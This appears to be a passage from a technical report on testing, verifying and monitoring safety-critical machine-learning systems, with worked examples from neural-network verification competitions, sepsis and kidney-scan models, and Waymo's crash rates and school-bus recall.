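Running more simulations doesn't correct errors in the simulator, and small errors can greatly distort the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose that when another car cuts in, the smallest gap between the cars in simulation follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The estimated probability of a collision is Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million. If real brakes leave the car half a metre closer than simulated ones, the true probability is Φ(−4.5), or about one in 290,000, which is about 12 times the estimate.

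To find such errors, a team can drive the car through a manoeuvre on a test track, recreate it in the simulator and compare the results. The team should use track runs that weren't used to tune the simulator. Some of these runs should come close to failure, because a simulator that reproduces gentle braking well may still model tyres inaccurately when they start to slide.

The sensors need a separate check. Some simulators skip the camera images and give the driving software a list of nearby objects, which tests its decisions but not its perception. Adding random errors to the list independently in each frame is only a partial fix, because a real detector's misses tend to persist from frame to frame. If the simulator drops a pedestrian from each frame with a 1 percent chance, the chance of missing the pedestrian in ten given frames in a row is 10⁻²⁰. If the simulator produces images, the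 team can recreate recorded scenes and check whether the detector misses the same objects in the real and simulated versions.

Other road users are harder to simulate because they react to the car. In a replay of a recorded drive, the vehicle behind follows its recorded path even if the tested car brakes earlier than the original did, so it may hit the tested car. Simulated drivers that react can give way more than real drivers do, which hides crashes. A hospital that replays old patient records has the same problem, because the records don't show how an earlier alert would have changed treatment.

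The draft guidance on the UN's 2026 driving rules includes a framework for judging a simulation's credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Under one proposed explanation, any virtual tests that an assessor uses to confirm the manufacturer's claims should stay within the "scope and capability" of the simulation tools. By that standard, a simulator checked only on dry roads could not support a claim about snow. Another proposal is to include a sufficiently broad range of real behaviour by other road users. The guidance explains the rules but adds no obligations.

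### Proving a property by splitting cases

Simulation checks one run at a time, whereas formal verification of a neural network checks a property for every input in a stated region. For example, it can check that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. A program called a solver searches the region for an input that breaks the property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

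Many networks are built from units that calculate max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of earlier values. Such a unit outputs z when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, and both cases are linear. Once the solver has assumed a sign for z in every unit, the whole problem is linear and standard methods solve it quickly.

The small network from the discussion of interval bounds shows why splitting helps. It calculates u = max(0, a − b) and v = max(0, a + b), and its answer is right if v − u is positive. Let a lie between 0.35 and 0.85 and b between 0.15 and 0.65. Interval bounds give a minimum margin of −0.2, which proves nothing. Since a + b is always positive here, v = a + b, and only u needs splitting:

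- If a ≥ b, then u = a − b and the margin is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is at least 0.3.
- If a ≤ b, then u = 0 and the margin is a + b, which is at least 0.7.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the network gives the right answer throughout the region.

A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the problem manageable for networks of that size by splitting units into cases as rarely as possible. Its solver temporarily allows a mismatch between a unit's input and output, repairs it, and splits the unit only after five repairs. It also keeps tightening the range of each value, which often shows that a unit can only be on one side of the bend. After splitting about 10 percent of the units, the solver could often settle the rest this way.

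Katz and colleagues applied the solver to 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the system that gives turning instructions to unmanned aircraft. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The solver took under eight hours in total to prove that 42 of them never advise "clear of conflict" in a set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

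A third property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The fault was in the property, which only people who understood collision avoidance could recognise.

### What solvers can prove now

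Solvers have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47, and most of the failures must come from the property that people had judged to be wrong. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with bounds that are tighter than simple intervals and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition.

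| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers with certified training | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

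The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 cases change only one pixel, so most units stay on one side of the bend. The transformers are tiny but hard to verify, because they contain curved functions that straight lines approximate poorly and because that set's designers had removed the easy cases. The road-sign networks are the most clearly relevant to driverless cars, and α,β-CROWN proved none of their 45 properties.

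Solvers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner returned one such result and the fourth-place tool returned 94. Vibecheck, built in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, came second and returned none.

A false proof is the worst mistake for a safety case and the hardest to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but usually nobody knows in advance whether a property holds. In the competition, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so this set was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT made ten errors elsewhere in the competition.

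Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a property proved by a tiny margin may fail on the aircraft's hardware. Katz and colleagues monitored rounding errors in their own solver but could not guarantee that its answers were sound. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Until that is routine, a safety team should run at least two independently written solvers and require a margin larger than the likely rounding error.

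### From a proved property to a safe system

A solver can check a property only if it is stated in terms of the network's inputs. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and "close and directly ahead" is a range of numbers. A camera network receives pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, so the property "detects every pedestrian" has no formal version. Researchers instead prove that small changes to particular photographs don't alter the network's answer. The 18 VGG-16 proofs therefore don't cover other photographs.

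Even realistic-sounding changes can be very small. In one set of 100 cases in the competition, a camera moves slightly in a room, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which are far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving car.

Another approach is to attach a second network that generates the images, as researchers did with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings, so a property can refer to positions instead of pixels. Several tools settled all 60 cases, and one property failed. But the proofs cover only views that the image generator can draw. If it never draws a wet runway at dusk, the proofs don't apply to that scene, so the team has to validate the generator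 as it would a simulator.

Most of these proofs also cover only single decisions. The properties in VNN-COMP concern a network by itself, and a separate competition covers the behaviour of a complete system over time (Sasaki et al., 2026). A network could give acceptable advice at every moment and still cause a collision by reversing that advice too often for the pilot to follow.

To rule that out, a solver has to calculate every position the aircraft could reach after one second, then every position they could reach from there, and so on to the end of the encounter. Each step usually adds some positions the aircraft could never reach, and over a long encounter these can make the result too imprecise to prove anything. The calculation also needs equations for how the aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond, and the proof applies only where those equations hold.

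## Testing in the new setting before release

Simulations and proofs depend on someone's description of the world, so a team must also test its model in the setting where people will use it. Teams usually do this in stages that gradually increase the model's effect on people. The first stage is external validation, which tests the finished model on stored data from the new setting. The team then runs the model on live data but hides the outputs from anyone who could act on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and others call it shadow mode. Next, in a supervised trial, people use the outputs while others watch for harm. Finally, the team releases the model to a few wards or streets and widens the release only while results stay within limits it set beforehand. For medical models, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds a randomised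 comparison with ordinary care before general use.

### External validation on stored data

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Its AUC was 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of stays and still missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. Random alerts in 18 percent of stays would have missed 82 percent.

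Part of the problem may have been that the model's predictions came too late. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. When Kamran and colleagues counted only the predictions made before treatment, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing (recounted in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). An external validation therefore has to check whether the model warns staff before they notice the problem themselves.

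*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a University of Michigan IHPI summary of a nine-hospital study, reports that Epic's sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A good result at one outside hospital is therefore limited evidence that a model will work well at another.

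The precision of a local test depends mainly on how many true cases it contains. If the sensitivity is p and n patients have the disease, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). To estimate a sensitivity of 90 percent to within 5 points, a hospital needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

patients with sepsis. If 2 percent of patients develop it, that means about 7,000 patients, or 14 months on wards that admit 500 a month. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes 865 cases and about 43,000 patients. These numbers buy one overall figure. A hospital that wants the same precision for patients over 80 needs 139 cases in that group alone. It also has to look for sepsis among patients without alerts, because otherwise it will never count a missed case.

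### Silent running

Stored records are tidier than a live data feed. Staff may have corrected entries later, and a record can list a blood test under the time a nurse drew the sample, hours before the result arrived. In a silent trial, the model gets only the data available when it makes each prediction, so the team learns how often data are missing or late and how many alerts staff would receive.

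*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys at the clinic, its AUC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, the balance of left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before feeding them in, the AUC rose to 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys. The faulty version harmed no patients, because doctors never saw its output.

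Dutta and colleagues trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 earlier records from the Mass General Brigham system, then ran it silently across nine of the system's hospitals. Over 198,494 hospital visits, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital should therefore fix its definition before it sees the results. The model had been trained using the Sepsis-3 definition. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms under that definition, it caught 82 percent of cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It also flagged 21 percent of all visits, and only 11 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

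The warnings in that trial also performed worse by one measure when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. The Sepsis-3 AUC fell to 0.75. Cutting off the scores at the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not cause a similar drop. The lactate result is hard to interpret because another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose with the same cut-off, which may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing of the scores.

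Some hospitals now use silent trials to prepare for approval. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that used a shadow-mode run to choose the system's settings and write its safety case. Practice varies widely, though. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported scores such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patients, and without that check a silent trial mostly tests whether the software runs on the hospital's systems.

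### Local thresholds and recalibration

The second Epic model can be retrained on each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had retrained it. For each health system, they found the alert threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100, that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

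| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. On the same visits, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, and possibly far fewer.

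The 60 percent figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If none of them gets a usable alert, the model catches 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, or about 42 percent of Michigan's cases.

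The AUCs in the table are based on the model's highest score during each visit, regardless of when it occurred. If every 15-minute prediction counts separately, Emory's AUC for sepsis at any later point in the stay falls from 0.90 to 0.76. A nurse deciding whether to act on the current score needs the AUC for separate predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies of such models for not examining their performance thoroughly enough.

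A hospital can also correct the probabilities themselves. The standard method, logistic recalibration, fits two numbers to local data:

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old)

The intercept a moves every prediction up or down. In the earlier example, where sepsis fell from 20 to 2 percent of patients and nothing else changed, a is about −2.5 and b is 1. The slope b corrects predictions that are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a prediction of 90 percent becomes 75 percent.

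As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so the AUC stays the same. In the first kidney trial, no threshold or recalibration could have helped, because the ranking was no better than chance. After the team fixed the file format, the ranking was good, but the old threshold still flagged 68 percent of the kidneys that didn't need surgery, so the right remedy was a new threshold.

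Recalibration does harm when it hides a fault. Suppose the new hospital's laboratory reports a test in different units, so the model overestimates the risk of every patient who has had the test. Recalibration lowers all the predictions until their average is right, but the model still overestimates risk for tested patients and now underestimates it for everyone else. When someone repairs the data feed, the predictions become too low for all patients. A team should find out why the probabilities were off before correcting them, then check the corrected probabilities separately for each ward and patient group. It also needs fresh cases to test the new threshold, because it has already used the earlier ones to choose that threshold.

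### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels from a new setting may take months to arrive, or cost too much to collect. The simplest substitute uses the model's own confidence. If qᵢ is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer for case i, the estimated accuracy over M cases is

(1/M) Σ qᵢ

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first adjust the probabilities until their average matches the known accuracy on labelled data from the old setting. Using one adjustment for all classes works badly when one class is rare. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that models are then often too confident about the common class and not confident enough about the rare one. They fit a separate adjustment for each class and combine several measures of confidence. In tests on six tasks, this cut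 the estimation error by 43 percent for real-world classification.

A model's predicted probabilities for each class can also be used to estimate its sensitivity. Suppose a model flags 100 patients with an average predicted sepsis risk of 30 percent and leaves 900 unflagged with an average predicted risk of 1 percent. These predictions imply that it catches 30 cases and misses 9, a sensitivity of 77 percent. If the unflagged patients at the new hospital actually have an average risk of 3 percent, the model misses 27 cases and its sensitivity is 53 percent, but the estimate is still 77 percent because the model's outputs are the same.

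*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. It also warns that changes in population and faults in the data can occur together. Both occurred in the kidney trial, so the assumption did not hold. Giving more weight to young infants in the old data would have corrected for the difference in age, but would not have fixed the file format.

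Baek, Jiang and colleagues found a different signal, agreement between models, which they describe in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). They took hundreds of existing networks and measured how often pairs trained on the same task gave the same answer, which needs no labels. When the networks' accuracies in the old and new settings fell on a straight line, as in the results of Miller and colleagues, the agreement rates fell on nearly the same line. A team can therefore fit

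Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b

from unlabelled data, and then use the same a and b to turn each model's old accuracy into an estimate of its new one.

For a rebuilt version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network with 95 percent accuracy on the old images, this line gives an estimated accuracy of about 88.6 percent on the new ones, compared with 87.9 percent from the line fitted to the true accuracies. Where agreement followed a line, such estimates had an average error of at most 2 percentage points.

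The method failed on tumour slides from a new hospital. A line explained only 26 percent of the variation in accuracy there and 23 percent of the variation in agreement. A team can spot this failure without labels, because the agreement rates are visibly scattered. But Baek and colleagues observed the link between the two lines only in the networks and data they tested, and nobody has proved that it holds for other shifts. If every network relies on the same scanner mark, they could all make the same mistakes and still agree.

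*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing methods rely only on evidence from the model under test, whose outputs become biased as conditions change. Its method adds evidence from a large general-purpose model, which should help unless that model has the same weakness. A low performance estimate is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a high one cannot replace the 139 labelled cases.

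### Supervised trials

Once staff see the outputs, the team is testing people and model together, and they can perform very differently from the model alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any other source. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor.

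On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and didn't always use the models' correct suggestions. Neither tests with simulated patients nor scores on medical exam questions predicted these failures.

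The participants were acting out scenarios, and people who are really ill might take more care. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also long out of date, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. Neither point makes the exam score a good predictor of how users will fare, so a company with a newer model would have to run the trial again to find out.

Live use also complicates the measurement. The usual research definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes its prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study of the second Epic model during live use. They found no change in sepsis rates after the switch from the first model, which is evidence against a large effect, though all four systems had already been using the first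 model's alerts.

Comparing results before and after a model is introduced can mislead in a similar way. Cull and colleagues reported 44 percent lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after one hospital introduced alerts from the first Epic model. Dutta and colleagues caution that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, the death rate is 20 percent. If staff then also diagnose 50 mild cases, all of whom survive, the rate falls to about 13 percent even though the alerts saved no lives. Randomly choosing which wards get the alerts first avoids much of this problem, as long as researchers count deaths among all patients, not only those diagnosed with sepsis.

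Few medical AI devices have had such a test. HealthDay (2026) reported that 2.5 percent of the 1,357 devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 were linked to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated three of the 1,357 for clinical effectiveness.

A safety driver supervises a driverless car during testing. Each time the driver takes over, the team can't see whether the car would have crashed, so it has to reconstruct the event in simulation. If the team only counts crashes, it measures the safety of the car and driver together.

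### Staged release and stopping rules

A supervised trial is usually too small to reveal rare failures, and the supervisor prevents some of them. A staged release removes the supervisor while few people are exposed. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public one city at a time, starting with Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed two years later and Los Angeles a year after that, and in 2024 the company started driving on a small scale in Austin. It kept its driverless cars off motorways during that period.

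A stopping rule states in advance what result will halt the expansion. Suppose human drivers in a new city have 4 crashes per million miles, and a company believes its cars have 1.3. It decides to halt if a fourth crash occurs within the first million miles. If the company is right, the chance of an unnecessary halt is 4 percent. If the cars crash twice as often as human drivers, the chance of a halt is 96 percent. If they crash as often as human drivers, the chance is only 57 percent, so a company that wants to rule out that crash rate needs more miles.

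The company can check this count every day without raising the chance of a false alarm, because the calculation already includes a fourth crash at any point in the million miles. A rule that halted the cars whenever their average crash rate so far exceeded the human rate would cause far more false alarms, because a single crash in the first 200,000 miles would trigger it.

Some events should stop a release even if they happen only once. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company ended its driverless operations that October. Outsiders still cannot calculate Cruise's crash rate because it did not publish its driverless mileage. A release plan should therefore require the company to record and publish miles as well as crashes.

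### Crash rates city by city

The best outside check on Waymo's expansion comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The mileage figures came from Waymo.

Counting crashes fairly was hard because companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, whereas human drivers leave more than half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues merged duplicates, removed events that did not qualify and read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes from all companies. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of these to the police, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

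Those 64 crashes in 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). The paper gives no intervals for single cities, but readers can calculate them from its crash counts if they treat the human rates as exact.

| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
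|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.63) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.13 to 3.7) |

The paper puts Waymo's crash rate in Austin 3 percent above the human rate, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts it 4 percent above, a difference due only to rounding. At the human rate, 555,000 miles would produce 1.93 crashes, and Waymo had two. One crash fewer would have put its rate 48 percent below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55 percent above. Even if Waymo's cars were 68 percent safer in Austin too, they would have two or more crashes over that distance about 13 percent of the time. The figure is therefore not evidence that they did either better or worse there.

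San Francisco is more informative, because Waymo's advantage there is clearly smaller than in Phoenix. Part of the reason may be that Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, while the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. In those figures, human drivers have slightly fewer injury crashes per mile around San Francisco than around Phoenix. But in Waymo's own benchmark, which follows the streets its cars use, the human crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The 35 percent reduction in San Francisco may therefore be an underestimate.

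The study's estimate of 81 percent fewer injury crashes probably overstates the cars' safety a little. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo was empty, so nobody inside it could be hurt. Judging crashes from written descriptions is also subjective, although Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

Waymo would need to drive more in Austin to show that its cars crash less often there than human drivers. If their true crash rate in the city were 68 percent below the human rate, Waymo would need about 4 million miles to have a better than 90 percent chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower. That is seven times what it had driven there by the end of 2024.

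## Monitoring after release and retesting after updates

A released model can perform worse because its developers update it or because its surroundings change, such as when a hospital replaces a scanner. Monitoring has to detect either kind of decline soon enough to limit the harm.

### What to watch

| What the team watches | How soon it can show a fault | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of patients with no blood test | Minutes to days | A change in the right answer for the same input |
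| Outputs, such as the number of alerts per day | Hours to days | The usual number of alerts on the wrong patients |
| Confirmed outcomes, such as sepsis diagnoses | Weeks to months | Cases that nobody diagnoses or reports |
| Overrides by staff | Hours to weeks | Alerts that never came, and errors that staff accept |
| Departures from the ODD | At once, if the system can measure the condition | Conditions that the ODD doesn't list |

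The signals that arrive quickly are indirect, but they work well for detecting crude faults. In the kidney-scan trial, the files arrived in a new format and the model flagged every kidney, so checking either the file format or the share of kidneys flagged would probably have exposed the problem within days.

Override rates are harder to interpret. If staff reject more alerts, the model may be getting worse or the staff may be tired of the alerts, while a drop in rejections may mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking. Someone has to review a random sample of both accepted and rejected alerts to find out which explanation is right.

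Accident reports aren't enough to catch a model's failures after release. US law requires reports to the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, but a patient whose sepsis a model missed looks like any other patient with sepsis, so perhaps nobody will suspect the software.

### A drift alarm in numbers

Engineers often call a shift that develops after release "drift". Suppose a hospital treats 50 patients with sepsis a month and its model normally misses 10 percent of them, or five a month. A fault then doubles the miss rate. The team raises an alarm when the misses in one month reach a limit c. If misses are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a normal month is

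P(X ≥ c) = Σ [50! / (i! (50 − i)!)] 0.1ⁱ 0.9⁵⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i from c to 50

Replacing 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.2 and 0.8 gives the monthly chance of catching the fault. The table assumes that the fault starts at the beginning of a month and that staff need one more month to confirm who had sepsis.

| Alarm limit (misses in a month) | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fault | Extra patients missed by then |
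|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 months | 2.2 months | 11 |
| 10 | 3.4 years | 2.8 months | 14 |
| 12 | 26 years | 4.5 months | 22 |

Lowering the limit from 10 to 8 spares about three patients and causes a false alarm every eight months. Confirming diagnoses immediately would spare five patients at any limit, so this hospital should probably focus on reviewing records faster. A hospital with five sepsis patients a month would need ten months to collect the same evidence.

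A monthly limit also discards what happened in earlier months. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps it:

S_new = max(0, S_old + misses − 7)

The 7 lies between the normal five misses and the ten that the fault would cause. Three months with nine misses each stay below a monthly limit of 10, but they raise S from 0 to 2, 4 and then 6. The team can choose the alarm level for S by simulating many fault-free months and counting how often S reaches each candidate level.

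False alarms become more frequent as a team monitors more signals. With 50 inputs, each checked daily at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, staff can expect a false alarm every two days on average. To keep people responding, a team should reserve urgent alarms for a few signals tied to harm and review the other signals weekly.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Confirmed outcomes are the most direct evidence of a model's accuracy, but staff change them by acting on alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the 40 cases, so only 20 patients develop sepsis. The alerts helped, but the share that look correct drops from 40 to 20 percent. If developers retrain the model on those records, it will assign such patients a risk of 20 percent and may stop flagging them.

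Staff can also make a model look better than it is by examining flagged patients more closely. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. Staff diagnose 57 of the 60, but only 20 of the other 40. The sensitivity calculated from the records is then 57/77, or 74 percent, when the true sensitivity is 60 percent.

More data of the same kind won't correct either error. The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts for a small random group of patients and track their outcomes, but this is hard to defend once there is good evidence that the alerts help. A hospital might restrict this to patients just above the alert threshold, where the benefit is least certain. It can also have doctors review a random sample of unflagged patients, and record the treatment that followed each alert so that developers can account for it. That adjustment works only if the records also show why doctors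 treated some patients and not others.

### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A monitor can also check each input before anyone acts on the output. A simple version takes the features fₖ that a network computes from the input and measures how far they lie from the training data:

d² = Σ (fₖ − μₖ)² / σₖ², summed over the features k

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature in training. If d exceeds a limit, the system abstains. It then hands the case to a person or falls back on something simpler, such as slowing the car.

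The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this check. A classifier with two possible answers usually turns its score z into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In a linear model, an input twice as far from the boundary between the answers has twice the score. A score of 2 gives 88 percent, 4 gives 98 percent and 20 gives nearly 100. An input unlike anything in training can therefore receive the highest confidence. Networks built from max(0, x) units tend to behave the same way far from their training data.

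Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so most warnings are false. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest gives 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones.

The decision to abstain depends on costs. If p is the probability that the answer is right, C the cost of an error and H the cost of handing over, abstaining is better when

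(1 − p)C > H

If an error is 100 times as bad as a handover, the system should abstain whenever p, the model's estimated probability of being correct, is below 99 percent. This rule depends on p being accurate. If the model's estimate is 99.5 percent but it is right only 95 percent of the time, the system still answers, even though answering is on average five times as bad as handing over.

These checks do little to catch errors on inputs that resemble the training data. The model may get such inputs wrong because it learned a shortcut or because the right answer has changed since training. For example, an X-ray from the usual scanner passes the distance check, and a model that relies on the scanner's mark will be confident in its prediction.

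### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its driverless cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the new predictions sometimes led the software to determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

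Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the software had reached most of the fleet. Outsiders found other cases. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, near students getting off. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events.

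Waymo installed a fix on its cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, eight weeks had passed since the first known case. NHTSA puts the fleet's driving at 2 million miles a week, so the cars drove about 16 million miles in that time, some of them with the fix already installed. The company counted 12 related citations and no collisions.

When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, all 3,067 vehicles already had the new software, so the recall itself did not change how they drove. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

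The district reported five more violations after 5 November, though some of those cars may not yet have had the fix. By 24 November it had documented 19 in all. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cited that figure and asked whether the company would stop driving at school times. The district says Waymo refused. In early December the district provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and it recorded two or three more violations afterward. Such a short test could easily miss the problem. A car that fails in one encounter out of 100 has about a 60 percent chance of completing 50 staged encounters without a failure.

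A case on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car had handed over the decision, as a cautious design should, but the worker got it wrong, so the November fix could have worked as intended without preventing this. A safety case that relies on remote staff therefore also needs their error rate, measured on the same video and under the same time pressure.

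By mid-January the district's count had reached 24. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report.

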